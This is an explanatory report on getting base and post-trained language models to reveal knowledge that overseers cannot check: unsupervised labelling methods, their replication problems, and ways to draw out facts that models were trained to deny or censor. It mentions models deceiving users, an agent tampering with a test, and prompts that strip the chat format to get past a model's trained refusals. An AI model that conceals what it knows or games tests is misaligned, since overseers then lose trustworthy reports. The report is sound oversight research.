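Wen and colleagues tested base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. The table shows the model's accuracy on new examples, depending on where its labels came from:

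| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On three tasks, the reference labels are the correct answers, and ICM nearly matched them. On Alpaca, the reference labels are one person's judgments, while the test uses the majority view of four people. ICM beat the individual human judgments there.

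Guessing a blogger's gender from their posts comes closest to the situation that worries overseers, because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached 80% without any correct labels. The researchers could check its answers only because the bloggers had stated their own gender.

The researchers also made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had their errors placed at random, and models given these labels did worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's mistakes fit that understanding too, and checking the labels for coherence won't expose them.

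ICM can also replace human labels in training an assistant. Wen and colleagues had the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. An earlier version of the paper, published by Anthropic, reported a stronger result with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that version, the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons.

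In both versions, the judge was one of Anthropic's production reward models. The experiment therefore shows that a base model's standard for a good reply is close to the one Anthropic trains for, but not that its judgments are correct.

ICM fails when the model doesn't already have the relevant concept. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had only the instruction to pick the better poem, and it did no better than chance. No unsupervised method could have succeeded, since nothing in the task revealed the preference for the sun.

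### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. They first showed the model a few examples with random labels. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correct examples. Much of the benefit therefore comes from showing the model what the task is. They then fed the model's predictions back as examples for the next round and removed contradictions, which closed 83% to 100% of the gap without ICM's search.

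They also found that the prompts in the original experiments ended with a space, which is unusual before a word in text prepared for Llama models. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, a base model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space slightly improved the results for prompts without examples, so part of ICM's apparent gain came from a weak baseline.

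On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct answers. It required all false answers to a question to have the same label, so one obviously false answer could reveal the rest. This casts doubt on the 90.9% result, but the results on the other tasks don't depend on this rule.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without the correct answers would not have known when to stop. Other researchers told them of similar trouble, but one of Wen's co-authors had independently replicated the original findings on a different base model with separate code.

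When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points. With the model's own labels, accuracy mostly didn't rise, and in some runs it fell almost to chance. They suggest that large training sets teach a model something new, which the model's own labels can't do. The evidence supports using base models to bring out concepts they already hold, but it gives little reason to prefer ICM to methods that take less compute.

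### When another pattern stands out more than truth

Labels can be coherent without being true. For example, a set of labels that marks every left-wing claim true and every right-wing claim false is also easy to predict. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built test sets where a method could settle on coherent but false labels like these. They tested prompting methods and probes on base versions of Llama 3.1. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from easy labelled examples, such as comparisons of numbers, and were then tested on harder claims.

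In one test, a base model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. Adding a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. A stated opinion can therefore sway a base model that hasn't been trained to please people.

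The researchers then tested the methods on political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes. An overseer could not have detected this problem from the labels' confidence and consistency alone.

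Methods also performed poorly when their training set had few or no bad examples. When 99% or 100% of the computer commands in a set were safe, no method that learned from it scored above 0.75 AUROC at spotting malicious ones. A probe trained only on easy labelled examples scored 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. This matters because overseers often look for rare events, such as one act of sabotage among thousands of ordinary actions.

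Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give the opinions scores near the middle, but every method they tested was almost as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Combining several probes or adding easy labelled examples helped in some tests but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

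According to the paper, people might not notice when the model has labelled the wrong property, because they would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against. The tests are harsher than most real tasks in some ways, and they did not include ICM, but the simple feedback method that rivals it failed along with the rest.

### Questions without the chat format

Another approach is to try to get around the deployed model's post-training. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested this on models that researchers had trained to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Two of the most effective methods were writing the beginning of the model's reply and having the model continue the user's side of the conversation.

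Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested similar methods on models with real concealment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly anyway, so they have at least some of the information. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions, selected 90 that often drew false answers, and compared the models' answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

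The experiments used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen3 model that also handles images. One of the best methods removed the chat template and its special tokens, so that the model just continued a document. The document described an exchange in which a censored Chinese AI gave the officially approved answer, then introduced the answer of an "Unbiased AI" for the model to write.

This prompt raised both the overall honesty score and the number of correct facts. Three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, each had honesty scores below 30% with ordinary questions. The prompt raised their scores substantially and reduced both refusals and false statements.

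The experiment removed the template and also used a prompt saying that the first answer was censored and asking for a better one, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The longer completions also gave the model more room to mention facts. Still, the prompt contained none of the missing facts, so they must have come from the model.

Other methods also made the models more honest. Putting sixteen questions with truthful answers before the test question helped, but so did sixteen ordinary exchanges unrelated to truthfulness. The researchers suggest that a long context weakens the effect of censorship training. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty had the largest effect on the smaller Qwen3 model. Over ten answers to each question, it raised the share of facts the model revealed from 26% to 73%, although none of the examples concerned the censored topics.

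No method removed every falsehood. Having the model continue the user's side of the conversation had worked well on planted secrets, but it drew less honest answers from both Qwen3 models than ordinary questioning did. Results from models with planted secrets therefore don't always apply to concealment that developers trained in for their own purposes.

The censored models were also good at judging their own answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model its own answer, presented it as another model's work, and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models did almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. Asking a model to confess to its errors was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

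None of these experiments used a base model. They show that someone with only the post-trained weights can sometimes recover what a base model might have said. But the researchers chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the results are weaker evidence about facts that the models never state in ordinary use.

### Testing base models for hidden abilities

Some people argue that developers should also run safety tests on base models. Post-training might hide a dangerous ability without removing it. For example, if trainers reward a chess program for playing close games but penalize it for winning, it will stop winning. Yet it may still be able to find the winning moves, and may even need to find them to avoid them.

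People often cite two anecdotes about GPT-4's base version to support this argument. In one, the model identified the researcher Eric Drexler from his text while he was using it as a writing assistant. In the other, a programmer gave it two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her drafts that included her name. An assistant trained to avoid speculation might never make such guesses, so ordinary tests could miss the ability.

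These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how often the model named the wrong person. Drexler has also published a lot on distinctive subjects, so the model may have recognized him by topic as much as by style. A proper test would give the base and post-trained versions the same unpublished texts by many authors and count how often each version names the right author.

The evidence suggests that post-trained models do better than base models on practical tasks. METR (2024), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, including programming, research questions and fixing servers. With the same simple software around the model, the base version succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the post-trained version from June 2023 succeeded on 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent produced a gain of about the same size.

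METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and expected that more work would narrow the gap between the base and post-trained versions. Even so, testing only the base model would have badly underestimated what GPT-4 could do as an agent. Post-training didn't help with everything. In exam results OpenAI published for GPT-4, the two versions had similar averages, but the base version scored 9 points higher in calculus.

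Developers have no reason to hide skills like programming, because they train models to be good at them. Abilities that post-training discourages, such as helping with cyberattacks, are more likely to be hidden. Even for those, testers can learn more from a model trained to be as helpful as possible without safety restrictions than from a base model, because it has the skills that post-training adds and will use them when asked. Base models are more useful when testers don't yet know which abilities to look for.

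### Does an imitator have a view of its own?

A base model learns to predict what people write, so it might contain only imitations of writers and no view of its own for an overseer to find. In the terms of the diamond example, it would then be a human simulator that imitates authors instead of judges.

To imitate authors well, a model must still track facts that the people in a text don't know. Suppose that in a story, some children expect to find cookies in the kitchen, but their father has secretly eaten them all. The story will probably continue with the children finding none, but a model that tracked only their beliefs would predict that they find some. It is also simpler to learn one picture of reality and treat lies, mistakes and fiction as departures from it than to learn a separate picture for every writer.

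A base model needs to represent what is true within a text, which may not be true in the world. To predict vampire stories, for example, it must learn that vampires avoid sunlight. Probes for truth work on base models across several subjects, so the models represent something that usually matches the facts. But in one post-trained Llama model, probes trained on ordinary facts also worked on statements that are true only in fiction.

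It is reasonable to conclude that a base model has something like a view on subjects where reality affects what people write. Its output reveals that view only when the prompt makes accurate text the likely continuation. The model will not contain facts that never affected any training text, such as what an agent did last Tuesday.

### Common errors and missing knowledge

A base model that predicts well repeats a misconception about as often as writers do. An overseer can reduce this by asking for the next line of a careful reference work instead of a forum post, but that fails if careful writers share the error. A search for coherent labels may fail too, because widely shared false beliefs often support one another. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect their methods to draw superhuman knowledge from very powerful base models.

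The blog-post experiment shows that a base model can beat human judges by combining weak clues from many texts. But on that task people merely lacked skill, and no popular false answer competed with the true one, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one does.

A base model also lacks whatever the deployed model learned in post-training. If reinforcement learning has made a model much better at mathematics, its base version's low confidence in a hard proof is weak evidence that the proof is wrong. Reinforcement learning can also improve recall. It has led models that were already post-trained to produce facts they had almost never produced before. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the deployed model doesn't know the right one.

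### From the base version to the deployed model

Even a correct answer from the base version doesn't establish what the deployed model believes, because post-training may have changed the belief, or the deployed model may have learned something while working on a task. There is good reason to expect the two versions to agree on simple facts. Activations copied from a base Llama model into its post-trained version nearly always had their usual effect, though nobody has shown the same for complicated judgments.

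The gap is widest in cases like the stolen diamond. If a deployed agent tampers with a test, its base version has no record of the tampering. An overseer can show the base model a log of the agent's actions and ask what happened, but the base model can only infer the answer from the log. It can detect signs of tampering that people missed, but it can't report anything that only the agent represented.

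Many overseers can't run the comparison because the model they are checking has no public base version. Outsiders with the post-trained weights can instead remove the chat format, as Casademunt and colleagues did. People who have access only to a company's chat service usually can't remove it, so they depend on the developer to run the test.

Researchers can also study what training changed without comparing answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on one narrow subject, and the differences revealed what that subject was. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small LoRA add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviours it learned. Both methods could suggest subjects to ask about, although post-training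 an assistant is much broader than narrow fine-tuning and may leave less readable traces.

### What a disagreement can show

When a model's base and post-trained versions give different answers, post-training may have suppressed the base version's answer, or the difference may have an ordinary cause, such as better skills, a different prompt or chance. Suppose an overseer asks 10,000 questions, and post-training has taught the model to hide what it knows on 200 of them. The base version gives a different answer on 180 of those. On the other 9,800, the versions differ 20% of the time for ordinary reasons. That makes 2,140 disagreements, of which only 180, or about 8%, involve hidden knowledge.

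The comparison is still useful in this example, because it raises the chance of finding hidden knowledge from 2% to 8% per question. The overseer can then use further checks to tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | What the overseer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Post-training suppressed the answer | Disagreements cluster on one subject, and the post-trained model gives the base version's answer when the question is framed differently |
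| Post-training corrected an error | The post-trained model does better on similar questions with known answers |
| The prompts differ | Disagreements occur on all kinds of subjects and mostly disappear when both versions read the same text |
| The base version imitated a mistaken writer | Its answer changes when the document seems to come from an expert |
| Chance | The answers vary when each version answers the same question many times |

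These signs can overlap. For example, the effects of censorship training may depend on the chat format, so removing the format could make the disagreement disappear whether suppression or an unsuitable prompt caused it. Comparing sensitive questions with equally hard ones on neutral subjects would help distinguish these causes, because an unsuitable prompt should affect both sets of questions.

Agreement between the versions is also limited evidence. Their answers aren't independent, because both versions learned from the same pretraining text and can share an error. The base version could also have picked up the same evasions if its training data included text written by AI assistants.

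A disagreement between the two versions also doesn't show which one is right. Casademunt and colleagues could tell that the censored models were withholding facts because they had a list of facts from another model. Without such a list, an overseer would have needed evidence from outside both versions, such as documents, measurements or an experiment.
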